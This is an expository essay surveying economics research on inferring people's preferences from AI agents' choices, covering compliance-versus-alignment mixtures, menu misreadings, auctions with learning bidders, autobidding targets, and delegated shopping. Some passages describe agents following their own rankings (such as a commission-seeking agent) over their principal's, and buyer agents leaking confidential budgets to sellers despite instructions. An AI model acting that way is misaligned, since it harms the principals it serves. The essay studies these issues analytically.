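An agent that books the central hotel three times as often as the quiet one therefore values it more by log 3, or about 1.1, on a scale set by how noisy its choices are. The bookings don't show whether either hotel was worth booking. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each standard model of behaviour, and how far real behaviour can depart from a model before the inferred reward is wrong.

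### Splitting an agent's choices in two

Real agents may act partly on their principals' preferences and partly on something else. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, supposes that an agent follows its principal with probability α and otherwise follows a ranking of its own. In either case, the chance of picking an option is proportional to its utility, which economists call Luce's rule. If *u* is the principal's utility and *v* the agent's, the agent picks *x* from menu *S* with probability

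ρ(*x*, *S*) = α · *u*(*x*) / *u*(*S*) + (1 − α) · *v*(*x*) / *v*(*S*),

where *u*(*S*) and *v*(*S*) are the total utilities of everything on the menu. Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance, and calls the similarity of *u* and *v* its alignment. A fully compliant agent and a fully aligned one make the same choices, but they are not equally safe to rely on. If the aligned agent became a little less compliant, its principal wouldn't notice. If the compliant agent had very different tastes, the same change could cost her a lot.

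Changing the menu can reveal that choices mix the principal's preferences with the agent's. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. In a mixture they usually do, because a new option that appeals mainly to the agent takes choices the agent would otherwise have made by its own preferences, and the remaining choices reflect the principal more. Suleymanov's example has three options, which could be a quiet, a central and an airport hotel. The principal's utilities are in the ratio 3:2:1, the agent's are 1:2:3, and the agent defers to the principal half the time.

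| | Quiet, of three | Central, of three | Airport, of three | Quiet, of two | Central, of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Agent alone | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Observed mixture | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

With the airport hotel on the menu, the agent books quiet and central equally often. Without it, the odds are 7 to 8.

If the analyst has also watched the principal choose from these menus, she can calculate α. She first measures how unstable the agent's odds are by multiplying across the two menus: 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45. Under Luce's rule this number would be zero. She then repeats the calculation with one factor from the agent and the other from the principal, both ways round, and adds the results: (1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5) + (1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45. The ratio of the first number to the second is 1/2, which is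 α. Neither ranking produces any instability by itself, so both numbers come from the conflict between the rankings, multiplied by α(1 − α) in the first and by 1 − α in the second. With α, she can subtract the principal's part from the agent's choices and recover the agent's own ranking.

Suleymanov proves that this method works whenever the agent's choices differ from the principal's. If they are the same, the data cannot distinguish an agent that complies with the principal from one that shares the principal's preferences.

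A platform with only agents' bookings is in a worse position. With four or more options and choices from enough different menus, the data nearly always determine the two rankings and their weights, provided that the odds of choosing one option over another change between menus. But the analyst can never tell from the data which ranking is the principal's. In Suleymanov's second example, four options have utilities of 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the principal and 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for the agent, which defers to the principal three quarters of the time. The choices would be the same if the two sets of utilities were swapped and the agent deferred one quarter of the time. Because the two rankings are opposites, the analyst can tell that there is a serious disagreement, but not whether the fourth option is the principal's favourite or least favourite. The analyst could settle this by assuming that the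 agent defers more often than not, but that would assume much of the loyalty the analyst set out to measure.

If the odds never shift, the analyst learns even less, because the agent might be perfectly aligned, perfectly compliant, or ignoring its principal.

Both rankings might belong to the principal. A faithful agent that books business trips and holidays for the same traveller could also produce a mixture if the log doesn't show which trips are which. Near-duplicates can also shift the odds. Someone who likes quiet and central hotels equally might split her bookings evenly when there is one of each, but when there are two almost identical quiet hotels, she might book the central one 50% of the time and each quiet one 25%. In the laboratory, an analyst has some protection against such errors, because every pair of menus that shows a conflict should give the same α. A further problem in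 the field is that the *u* in the agent's choices is the principal's utility as the agent understands it, so an agent that has misjudged her could defer every time and still book the wrong hotel.

### When the agent misreads the menu

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) attribute the error to the agent misunderstanding which options it has. In their example, someone asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization in the economics literature. The agent interprets that literature more broadly and recommends an article from the *Annual Review of Political Science*. In their model, the agent has a strict ranking and picks its favourite from the menu as it interprets it. Nobody else sees this interpretation, which may leave out real options or include unavailable ones.

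Kops and Tsakas assume that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the agent's reading of it. An analyst can then infer part of the agent's ranking by comparing its choices from a menu and from a larger one that contains it. If the agent picks the quiet hotel from the smaller menu and the central one from the larger, it must have had the quiet hotel in mind both times, so it ranks central above quiet. An agent's choices fit the model if and only if the rankings revealed this way never form a cycle. But the choices may reveal little. In one of Kops and Tsakas's examples, the choices among three options reveal how only two of them compare, and the third could be anywhere in the agent's ranking. Every recommendation could therefore suit the principal even if the agent's ranking differed from hers.

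To recover the whole ranking, the analyst needs a stronger assumption: the agent reads one menu as part of another exactly when it really is. Kops and Tsakas prove that the only misreading this allows is a relabelling, in which the agent always mistakes a given option for the same other one. Three conditions on its choices are necessary and sufficient:

- It picks different options from different one-option menus.
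- Its choices from pairs contain no cycle.
- If it picks the same option from a small menu and from a larger one that contains it, it also picks that option from every menu in between.

The analyst can discover the relabelling by offering one option at a time, and then work out the ranking from the other choices.

An agent can meet all three conditions and still recommend hotels that aren't available. Suppose it ranks the quiet hotel first, the central one second and the airport one third, as its principal does, but mistakes the quiet hotel for the central one, the central for the airport one, and the airport for the quiet one. When the menu is central and airport, the agent thinks it is airport and quiet, so it recommends the quiet hotel, which isn't on the menu. It recommends an unavailable hotel on four of the seven possible menus. When the menu is quiet and central, it recommends central,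 which is available but which both the agent and its principal rank below quiet.

Kops and Tsakas rule this out by also requiring that the agent's reading of a menu stay the same when the agent rereads that reading. Together with the previous assumption, this forces the agent to read every menu correctly. Its choices then satisfy Samuelson's condition, so no two of them reveal opposite preferences. Conversely, an agent that meets Samuelson's condition on every menu makes feasible and consistent recommendations, and the analyst can recover its full ranking. She still has to compare that ranking with evidence from the principal to find out whether it is aligned with the principal's. The commission agent would also pass Samuelson's test, and the analyst would recover its ranking by commission.

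Feasibility alone is very weak evidence. Kops and Tsakas prove that an analyst who knows only that the agent recommends hotels with available rooms can infer nothing about how the agent ranks hotels, because it may have noticed only the one it recommended.

### Two customers in one hotel

Even faithful agents can leave a platform without the information it needs. Gupta's *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) opens with an example in which two customers ask their agents to book a hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, and at current prices the same hotel is best for both. Both agents correctly book it. The platform must then decide between soundproofing and transport links, but the two bookings look the same in its log.

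Gupta gives a condition for when a log is enough. Suppose the customers fall into types, and let *p* be the share of each type. Let *A* be a table of how likely each type's agents are to take each action the platform records. The overall shares of the actions in the log are then *q* = *Ap*. Let *d* be how much better one investment is than the other for each type. The platform wants to know the average of *d* across its customers. The log determines this average for every possible mix of customers if and only if *d* is a weighted sum of the rows of *A*, meaning that each action can be given a fixed score such that the average score for each type equals that type's *d*. The platform can then find the average of *d* by averaging the scores over its log.

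In Gupta's numerical example, agents for both types take the first action with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and the value differences are −0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the first action is booking this hotel and the second is booking another. Soundproofing is then worth 0.3 less than transport links to a customer with a meeting, and 0.5 more to a customer who wants quiet. Any scores the platform chose would have the same average for both types, so the averages could not be −0.3 for one and 0.5 for the other. The log would show the same 80–20 split for any mix of customers, but the average value of choosing soundproofing would be −0.3 if they all had meetings, 0.5 if they all wanted quiet, and somewhere in between for a mixed population.

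The platform also can't avoid the risk of a bad decision. Suppose it chooses soundproofing with probability *t*. If all the customers have meetings, its expected regret (the value it gives up by not choosing the better investment) is 0.3*t*. If they all want quiet, it is 0.5(1 − *t*). Raising *t* increases the first and reduces the second, so the worst-case expected regret is smallest when they are equal, which is 0.1875 at *t* = 0.625. If the platform doesn't randomize, the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve is 0.3, by choosing soundproofing. More bookings would not change these numbers, because they would only confirm the 80–20 split.

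The problem would be solved if the two types behaved differently. Suppose that agents for customers with meetings booked this hotel only 60% of the time, while agents for the other type booked it 80% of the time. Scores of 1.3 for booking it and −2.7 for booking another would then work, because the average would be 0.6 × 1.3 − 0.4 × 2.7 = −0.3 for customers with meetings and 0.8 × 1.3 − 0.2 × 2.7 = 0.5 for the others. If 70% of all bookings were for this hotel, the overall average would be 0.1, in favour of soundproofing.

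The two probabilities must differ enough for the estimate to be useful. If they were 80% and 79%, suitable scores would be 16.5 and −63.5. An error of one percentage point in the measured share of bookings would then move the estimate by 0.8, the full width of the original interval. Gupta found the same problem in simulations with four types of customer. When behaviour differed only very slightly between types, the interval was typically as wide as if the types had behaved identically, even with 5,120 bookings and another 2,560 observations of each type to estimate how its agents behave.

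Whether the platform can infer travelers' preferences also depends on what it records. Suppose that under one page layout, agents for travelers who want quiet book the first hotel and other agents book the second, and that under another layout they do the reverse. If the platform assigns layouts at random and records them, it can tell the two types of traveler apart perfectly. If it doesn't record them and the layouts are equally common, both types book each hotel half the time, so the platform can't tell them apart from their bookings.

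Gupta doesn't attribute the problem to delegation, since two people who booked the same hotel for themselves would look alike too. But someone who browses for herself may leave other traces, such as a search filter for quiet rooms, that an agent may not leave if it books without browsing. The agent may have information about exactly why its customer wants the hotel, and Gupta suggests recording it.

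An agent's current behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what it will do after the hotel has changed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an agent's model of the world, meaning how it thinks things affect each other and which outcomes it values, can be only partly inferred from its behaviour. Under new conditions, an observer may be able to narrow the agent's choice only to a set of possible actions.

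### The same incomes, different welfare

Economists often judge a policy by how people respond to it, and delegation can make the response itself hard to interpret. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, study this for income tax, in a world where agents decide how much their principals work. A worker with productivity θ who works ℓ hours earns *y* = θℓ and pays tax *T*(*y*). Her utility is *u*(*c*) − *v*(ℓ), where *c* is what she has left to spend and *v* is the burden of working. Zhang and colleagues define the marginal execution wedge as

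ξ = *u*′(*c*) · [1 − *T*′(*y*)] − *v*′(ℓ) / θ.

The first term is what she gains from the part of another dollar of earnings that she keeps. The second is the burden of the work it takes to earn that dollar.

Suppose she earns $25 an hour and keeps $20 of it. If her agent has her work until another hour would be a $20 burden to her, the wedge is zero. If the agent has her work until the last hour is a $26 burden, the wedge is negative, and she would be $6 better off without that hour. If the agent stops when another hour would be a $15 burden, the wedge is positive, and she would gain $5 by working that hour.

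A faithful agent leaves a wedge of zero as long as it could have chosen slightly more work or slightly less, which is what economists mean by an interior optimum. If the wedge were positive, a little more work would make her better off, and if it were negative, a little less would. (An agent that has already filled every hour she is able to work could be faithful and still leave a positive wedge.)

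Now suppose the government changes the tax schedule so that she owes *q* more at her current income, and her income changes by Δ*y* in response. She has (1 − *T*′)Δ*y* − *q* more to spend and works Δ*y*/θ more hours. If both changes are small, her utility changes by about

*u*′(*c*) · [(1 − *T*′)Δ*y* − *q*] − *v*′(ℓ) · Δ*y*/θ = −*u*′(*c*) · *q* + ξ · Δ*y*.

The first part of the result is the cost of the extra tax. The second is the effect of her response, which disappears when ξ is zero. At her own best choice, the income she would lose by working slightly less is worth the same to her as the rest she would gain. Economists call this the envelope condition. It lets them evaluate a small tax reform from the weight they give to a dollar for different people, the distribution of incomes and the size of people's responses, without knowing how much anyone dislikes working.

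Under delegation, those statistics may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues prove this by constructing two economies in which productivity is spread evenly between 1 and 2, everyone has the same tastes, and the same flat tax applies. In the first, each agent sets a target income equal to its principal's productivity, and the principal earns that amount. In the second, the agents for the least productive quarter of workers and the most productive quarter swap targets, so a worker with productivity 1.1 earns 1.85 and one with productivity 1.85 earns 1.1. The swap leaves the distribution of incomes unchanged. When the tax rate on extra earnings rises, agents with the same target cut it by the same amount in both economies. The elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to the share of extra earnings that workers keep, is therefore also the same.

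The welfare effects differ because different people earn each income in the two economies. In the first economy, the worker who earns 1.1 works 1 unit, while in the second she is more productive and works only 0.59. With Zhang and colleagues' utility function and a tax rate of 20%, the wedges are about −1.39 and −0.44. Both workers work too much for their own good, so a reform that slightly reduces their incomes helps both in this respect. But the first gains about three times as much from each unit of income she gives up. The government can't see this difference, even though it measures every income and every response correctly. Zhang and colleagues call such income "welfare-opaque".

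Their other construction keeps the agents the same and changes what the workers want. It adds a term to a worker's utility that is zero at her current hours and rises slightly with each extra hour. She is as well off as before and values a dollar the same, but the wedge is larger because extra work now bothers her less. If she chose her own hours, she would work more, and the government would see the change in her income. An agent that hasn't learned of the change keeps her hours the same. The statistics also stay the same, including the weight the government gives to her money, but the reform has a different effect on her welfare.

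Knowing the average wedge would not be enough either. Suppose half the workers at some income have a wedge of −0.2 and never respond to taxes, while the other half have a wedge of 0.2 and do respond. The average is zero, but everyone whose income the reform lowers was already working too little. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight each worker's wedge by how strongly her income responds. A government that knew this weighted wedge could again calculate the effect of a small reform.

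Similar reasoning applies to hotel prices, although a booking is all or nothing. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $140 for a room and books it herself at that price. If the price goes up by a dollar and she stays at home, she loses nothing, because the room was worth exactly what she paid. If an agent books for her with the same $140 limit, the demand curve is the same, whatever the room is worth to her. But when the price rises from $140 to $141 and the agent stops booking, she is $50 better off if the room is worth only $90 to her, and $20 worse off if it is worth $160.

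Zhang and colleagues' proofs show that such economies are possible, but not that they are common. The agents in the first construction are rather artificial, since each aims at a target income that has little to do with what its principal wants. Zhang and colleagues also ran 4,500 tests on AI models and found that models given conflicting instructions could depart from the worker's best choice in either direction. Economists had already studied how to tax people who make mistakes when they choose for themselves. Zhang and colleagues add a separate decision-maker whose execution rule the government can't see. Even with a nonzero wedge, a worker may be better off with her agent than without it. The agent might book her for one shift too many, but find her much better-paid shifts than she could have found herself.

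## Theory: why a loyal agent may bid something other than its principal's value

An agent can know exactly what an item is worth to its principal, act in her interest, and still bid a different amount, because the best bid depends on the rules of the market and on the other bidders. An analyst who reads the agent's bids as the principal's valuations can therefore be badly wrong.

### One value, two bids

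In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. In a second-price auction, she pays the second-highest bid instead. Suppose two agents are bidding for a hotel room that is worth $80 to one of their principals. Each agent knows what the room is worth to its own principal, but knows only that its value to the other principal is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

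In the second-price auction, her agent should bid $80, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding $90 would change the result only if the other bid were between $80 and $90, and the agent would then pay more than the room is worth to her. Bidding $70 would change the result only if the other bid were between $70 and $80, and the agent would then lose a room it could have had for less than $80. Economists call an auction truthful when bidding one's value is the best policy whatever the others do.

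In the first-price auction, a bid of $80 can't gain anything, because the agent would pay $80 for a room worth $80. A lower bid wins less often but leaves some surplus. If the other agent bids half its principal's value, its bids are spread evenly between $0 and $50, so a bid of *b* in that range wins with probability *b*/50. The expected surplus is

(80 − *b*) · *b*/50,

which is highest at *b* = 40. Since the same reasoning leads the other agent to bid half its principal's value, neither has a reason to change. Bidding below value in this way is known as bid shading.

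The principal does equally well in both auctions. In each, her agent wins 80% of the time and pays $40 on average when it wins, for an expected surplus of $32. But the agent bids $40 in the first-price auction and $80 in the other, so an analyst can't infer the principal's value from a bid without knowing the auction's rule. An analyst who treated winning bids in first-price auctions as valuations would conclude that no buyer ever gained, because winners pay what they bid. The analyst also needs to know the number of bidders. With five instead of two, the agent would bid $64 in the first-price auction.

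### Misreporting to one's own agent

Agents that bid repeatedly can learn from experience. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each tell a software agent what an item is worth. The agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for the same kind of item, such as an advertising slot. They try to minimise regret, which is how much more they would have earned by making the best single bid every time. In one common method, multiplicative weights, an agent gives every possible bid a weight and chooses bids at random in proportion to the weights. After each auction, it raises the weights of the bids that would have done better.

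Suppose two such agents meet in second-price auctions, and their users have truthfully reported values of $1 and 50 cents. Neither agent ever bids more than its user's reported value. At first both bid throughout their ranges, and the low-value agent sometimes wins. The high-value agent soon learns to bid above 50 cents, since such bids always win. From then on, every bid open to the low-value agent earns nothing, so its weights stop changing. Its bids remain scattered between zero and 50 cents, with somewhat more weight on the higher ones because of its early wins. The high-value agent also stops learning, because in any given auction every bid above 50 cents wins at the same price.

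In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the high-value user therefore wins almost every auction and pays about 27 cents on average, whereas truthful bidding would have made the price 50 cents. Neither agent has failed its user, since the loser couldn't have won with any bid it was allowed to make, and the winner couldn't have paid less. Yet both agents usually bid below their users' values, even though economists regard this kind of auction as the standard way to get people to bid truthfully.

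A user can take advantage of this by lying to her own agent. Suppose the item is worth 40 cents to her and 50 cents to her rival. If both tell the truth, she always loses. If she tells her agent that the item is worth $1, she wins almost every time at about 27 cents and gains 13 cents per auction. The log would record a valuation of $1 and a surplus of 73 cents, more than five times the true surplus. The item would also go to the person who values it less.

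The rival can exaggerate too, but exaggerating doesn't benefit both users. When one user's report is very high, the average price is close to half of the other's report, so the high reporter profits as long as the other report is somewhat below twice her true value. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria in which one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports a value low enough for the first to profit, and they see no natural way to predict which equilibrium will occur.

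In first-price auctions, users do best by telling their agents their true values. Suppose one user values the item at $1 and the other at 50 cents. The low-value agent's bids rise to nearly 50 cents, and the high-value agent learns to bid just above them. The winner therefore pays roughly what the other user reported, as in a second-price auction with truthful bids. If a user with a value of 40 cents exaggerated to beat the 50-cent user, she would pay about 50 cents and lose about 10 cents each time. An analyst who can see what users told their agents would therefore have better data from a first-price market. The bids themselves would still mislead her, because the winning agent bids only about 50 cents for an item its user values at $1.

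Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for agents that rarely choose bids that have clearly done worse in the past, and only if the pattern of bidding settles down. The result fails in some other auctions where winners pay their own bids. They simulate one with two advertising slots, the better of which gets twice as many clicks, and two users who both value a click at $1. In equilibrium, one user reports as high a value as possible and the other reports about 54 cents. The users keep 89% of the total value and the auctioneer gets 11%, compared with 31% if both users had reported truthfully.

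In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) extend the second-price result to other truthful auctions that don't involve chance, but find that it depends on how fast the agents learn. If the losing agent learns strictly faster than the winning one, it learns to bid its user's value in many auctions, including second-price ones. Agents also learn to bid truthfully if their users' values change from round toround, because the losing agent then wins often enough to find out which bids are worth making. An auctioneer can get the same result by occasionally letting a lower bidder win at random. Aggarwal and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents using Q-learning, another common method, showed the opposite pattern, bidding truthfully in second-price auctions and colluding in first-price ones. So an analyst may need to know how the agents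 learn as well as which auction they are in.

If agents can also pay each other, second-price bids may become even less informative about principals' values. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that the agent with the highest value can then influence how the others learn to bid, and that the resulting collusion could leave the seller with no revenue.

### When every user can misreport

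Kolumbus and Nisan, in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, extend the analysis from auctions to games in general. Each user enters private information into her agent, the agents play many rounds, and the user's true preferences determine how well she has done. The users are thus playing a second game, in which each chooses what to enter. Kolumbus and Nisan call this second game manipulation-free if no user can gain by misreporting while everyone else tells the truth.

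In one of their examples, with the numbers scaled up, two firms sell the same product. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs to make, and the agents decide how much to produce. The price is $120 minus $1 for every unit produced, and the true cost is $60 per unit. If both firms report the truth, each agent produces 20 units, the price is $80 and each firm earns $400.

One firm can do better by telling its agent that a unit costs only $45. Its agent then produces 30 units, the rival's agent cuts back to 15, and the price is $75. The firm earns $15 on each unit, or $450 in total. Thirty units is too many given the rival's 15, but the rival's cutback more than makes up for this. An agent that only learns the best response to its rival's output would not discover this strategy, because it doesn't consider how its own output will change the rival's.

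The rival can do the same. In equilibrium both firms report a cost of $48, each agent produces 24 units, the price falls to $72 and each firm earns $288. Both firms would have earned more if they had told the truth, though their customers gain from the lower price. An analyst who believed the agents' cost figures would calculate a profit of $576 for each firm, twice the real amount.

In other games, misreporting helps both users or leaves them no better or worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan analyse a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match, the other wants them to differ, and each player has one private payoff. The true payoffs are 2 and 3, but in equilibrium the players report 3 and 1/3. Each player earns exactly what they would have earned if both had reported truthfully, but the misreporting makes the reports useless as welfare data.

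### Hiring someone with different aims

People played similar games through human agents long before there was software to do it. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, consider owners who care only about profit but can pay their managers partly for sales. If *S* is revenue and *C* is cost, the manager maximises

α(*S* − *C*) + (1 − α)*S* = *S* − α*C*.

A manager with α below 1 therefore acts as though production were cheaper than it is. For the two firms above, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives α = 0.8, so each manager treats a cost of $60 as $48. This is the same cost that the firms reported to their software agents, because changing a manager's incentives has the same effect as lying to an algorithm about costs.

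The direction of the distortion depends on how the firms compete. If they sell somewhat different products and compete on price, each owner wants her rival to charge more, so she pays her manager to hold sales back, which amounts to exaggerating costs. In both cases, these incentives can influence the rival's manager only if he knows about them or learns of them through experience.

Bargaining gives a principal an even simpler reason to misstate her value. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. If she negotiates for herself, the seller may hold out for nearly all of that. But if she sends an agent who has no authority to pay more than $16,000, and the seller knows that the agent can't get new instructions in time, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller accepts, anyone who takes the agent's limit as the buyer's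 value will calculate her surplus as zero, when it is actually $4,000.

Schelling's other tactic is to bargain through someone with different incentives. A driver who threatens to go to court over a minor accident may not be believed, but an insurance company's threat is more credible because the company has a reputation to protect in future cases.

Both tactics work only if the other side can see the commitment, and both can backfire. If the seller has already bound himself to accept nothing below $19,000, there is no sale, even though the house was worth $20,000 to the buyer and the seller may have been willing to take much less than he demanded. An analyst reading the log would see a buyer who would pay at most $16,000 and a seller who wanted at least $19,000, and would reasonably but wrongly conclude that they had nothing to gain from trading.

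Hadfield and Koh expect these tactics to become easier with AI agents. A principal faces practical limits in shaping a human agent's preferences, but she may be able to give software almost any preferences she likes. Agents may also be able to read each other's code, which could make a commitment visible. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom, in which principals choose their agents' preferences to gain an advantage and end up destroying some of the surplus they are bargaining over.

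### Buying as much as the target allows

Many advertisers ask their agents to maximise something other than surplus. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, explain that advertisers often find it hard to say what a click or a sale is worth in money. They may instead ask for as much value as possible, subject to a minimum return on what they spend. If the target return is τ, the agent maximises total value on the condition that

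total value ≥ τ × total spending.

Suppose τ is 1, and the agent can buy one item worth $10 for $2 and another worth $5 for $12. Buying both gives $15 of value for $14, which meets the target, so the agent buys both. Adding the second item reduces the surplus from $8 to $1. The target applies to the average and not to each purchase, so the profit on the first item can offset the $7 loss on the second.

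In a truthful auction, such an agent does best by bidding the same multiple of value for every item. Here it could bid 2.5 times the value, or $25 for the first item and $12.50 for the second. An analyst who assumed the agent was maximising surplus would infer that the second item was worth at least $12, since the agent paid that much for it. If she treated the bids as valuations, she would calculate a surplus of $23.50.

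Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on what the advertiser wants. A new company may want as many customers as possible at an acceptable average cost, and the second purchase then serves it well. If the advertiser wants profit, the target is misspecified. Raising τ to 2 would exclude the second item, because $15 of value is less than twice the $14 spent. But it would also exclude a second item worth $12 at a price of $10, which would have added $2 of profit. The best target depends on prices that the advertiser usually doesn't know in advance.

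The two kinds of bidder can also be hard to tell apart. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) gives the example of an advertiser who can have an outcome worth $1 or one worth $10, and who insists on at least a dollar of profit for every dollar spent. If the smaller outcome is free, the larger one gives her more profit at any price up to $9. Her rule excludes it above $5, so she chooses it whenever the rule allows, exactly as someone who wants as much value as possible would.

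The budgets and targets that advertisers give their agents can be strategic too, so they may not reveal preferences any better than bids do. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) shows that an advertiser can gain by misreporting her budget to her own agent when the agents bid in second-price auctions. According to *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023), truthful instructions are best in first-price auctions if agents bid the same multiple of value for every item, while many other formats reward misreporting. First-price auctions also give advertisers less reason to misreport to the learning agents that Kolumbus and Nisan study.

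### Agents that give their buyers away

A principal may also withhold information from her agent because the agent could reveal it to sellers. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a language model shop for wireless headphones by talking to another model that played a sales assistant. Some buyer agents received a budget between $50 and $500 and strict instructions to keep it confidential. Others received only a description of a consumer, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters or a consultant who travels frequently. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

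The researchers had assigned each description a dollar amount that none of the models saw. On average, the estimate rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar in that amount. For the confidential budgets, the estimate rose by only 21 cents per extra dollar of budget. Estimates averaged $111 for buyers with $50 to spend and $222 for buyers with $500.

The buyer agents revealed information about their principals mainly through how they shopped. An agent shopping for the graduate student deliberated over a $40 price difference, while one shopping for an audiophile asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $399.99. When Alavi and Nozari removed every reference to the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. Removing financial language from the original descriptions lowered the figure more, to 85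 cents. They conclude that instructing an agent to be discreet won't solve the problem, because the agent reveals the information by doing its job well.

The experiment used no real consumers, and the researchers decided how much each type of person would pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, which may have made it easier to infer what the buyers would pay. The sales assistant never used the estimates to set prices. The experiment is good evidence that a seller could rank buyers by how much they are likely to spend, but weaker evidence that it could learn what a particular person would pay.

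Sharing even a rough ranking could cost the principal money. Suppose a consultant would pay $260 for headphones that sell for $150, and so would gain $110 by buying them. If the seller could tell and charged her $250, she would gain only $10. She might do better to tell her agent that she is a student, although it could then overlook the noise cancellation she needs on flights. An analyst who studied the agent's choices would then infer the tastes of the student she pretended to be instead of her own.

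Alavi and Nozari propose defences that change how buyers delegate. An intermediary could rewrite each buyer's description as a generic request, agents could present different personas in different sessions, or a service could pool buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. All of these reduce personalisation or consistency. They could also leave an analyst with less information, since a generic request reveals less about the person who made it. Gupta's suggestion that platforms record why each customer wants a hotel has a similar drawback, because customers have less reason to be candid if hotels can use the answers to set prices.

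### Working back from bids to values

An analyst who knows how an agent bids can sometimes reverse the calculation. In a first-price auction, let *H*(*b*) be the probability that a bid of *b* wins, and let *h*(*b*) be the rate at which this probability rises with the bid. An agent that chooses *b* to maximise (*v* − *b*) · *H*(*b*) will raise its bid until the better chance of winning is just offset by the higher price, which happens when

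*v* = *b* + *H*(*b*)/*h*(*b*).

In the hotel auction, *H*(*b*) is *b*/50 and *h*(*b*) is 1/50, so *v* = 2*b*, and the bid of $40 reveals a value of $80. With bids from enough similar auctions, the analyst can estimate *H* without knowing anyone's value, and economists have done this with data from real auctions. The method assumes that the agent maximises expected surplus and has an accurate idea of its chances of winning.

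If an advertising agent bids a fixed multiple of value, the analyst needs to know the multiple to recover the values. If it is 2.5, dividing bids of $25 and $12.50 by it gives the correct values of $10 and $5. Without the multiple, she can tell that one item is worth twice as much as the other, but not whether either was worth its price. Aggarwal and colleagues point out in their survey that in first-price auctions, the best bid for an agent with a budget or a return target is no longer a fixed multiple of value, so the calculation is harder. The analyst also recovers only the value the agent used, which is often a machine-learning prediction of clicks or sales and will be wrong if the prediction is wrong.

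When Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents compete in second-price auctions, the winner's bids eventually spread evenly from just above the loser's reported value up to the winner's own reported value. An analyst could learn little from a single bid but could infer both reported values from a long series. She would still learn only what the users had told their agents, such as the $1 that one user reported for an item worth 40 cents to her.

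To work out the true value from the report, the analyst also needs to know how principals misreport. She can work out the true costs of the two firms that reported $48 if she knows that those costs are equal and that both firms chose their best reports. Each report is then (6*c* − 120)/5, where *c* is the true cost, so a report of $48 implies a cost of $60. She can't work out users' values in the second-price auctions, because users with many different values would all report the highest number allowed. She can't do it for Schelling's buyer either, because someone who limits her agent to $16,000 might value the house at $17,000 or at $30,000.

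## Experiments that compare people with the agents acting for them

In an experiment, researchers can learn what a house is worth to someone like Schelling's buyer by watching her choose for herself or asking her what she thinks of the deal. They can also set the value in advance by promising her a fixed sum if she gets the house. An agent that looks faithful under one of these methods can look poor under another.

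### Past choices or written instructions

Ellis and Huang tested what an AI agent needs to know about a person to choose as she would. In early 2026, they had American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. One pair, for example, offered a sure payment or an 80% chance of a larger one. Each subject then wrote a prompt to guide an AI agent in similar choices, and later made 13 new choices herself.

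Ellis and Huang treat the 13 new choices as the subject's true preferences. They didn't tell subjects this, because a subject who knew might have tried to make her choices match her prompt. Subjects did know that an agent's choice might determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to write useful instructions.

Ellis and Huang's analysis covers 267 people, after they excluded a few whose prompts were useless and others who had pasted text into theirs. For each person, they set up two agents using the language model Claude Opus 4.5. The agent that saw the person's first 13 choices matched 74% of their later ones, and the agent that saw only their prompt matched 71%. The difference is small but statistically significant, and GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

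However, an agent that knew nothing about the subject still matched 65% of her choices. Giving the agent her past choices reduced the remaining errors by only about a quarter, and giving it her prompt reduced them by about a sixth. The agent with her past choices matched 99% of the time on the easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average. On the other pairs, where tastes matter more, it matched about 70% of the time.

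A better agent might not have been able to do much more with the same information. When Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model of risk aversion to each subject's first 13 choices, it predicted 75% of the later ones. The agent needed only two past choices to do as well as it did with the prompt, provided that they came from the harder pairs. Two easy choices raised the match rate only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone makes the same easy choices.

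Subjects seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang asked Claude to write a prompt from each subject's first 13 choices, and an agent that saw only this prompt matched 73% of the subject's choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while subjects' own averaged 239. Subjects mentioned the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning far more often than Claude did, while Claude more often mentioned "expected value". But length and vocabulary don't fully explain why Claude's prompts did better, because prompts that GPT-5.4 wrote did no better than the subjects' own.

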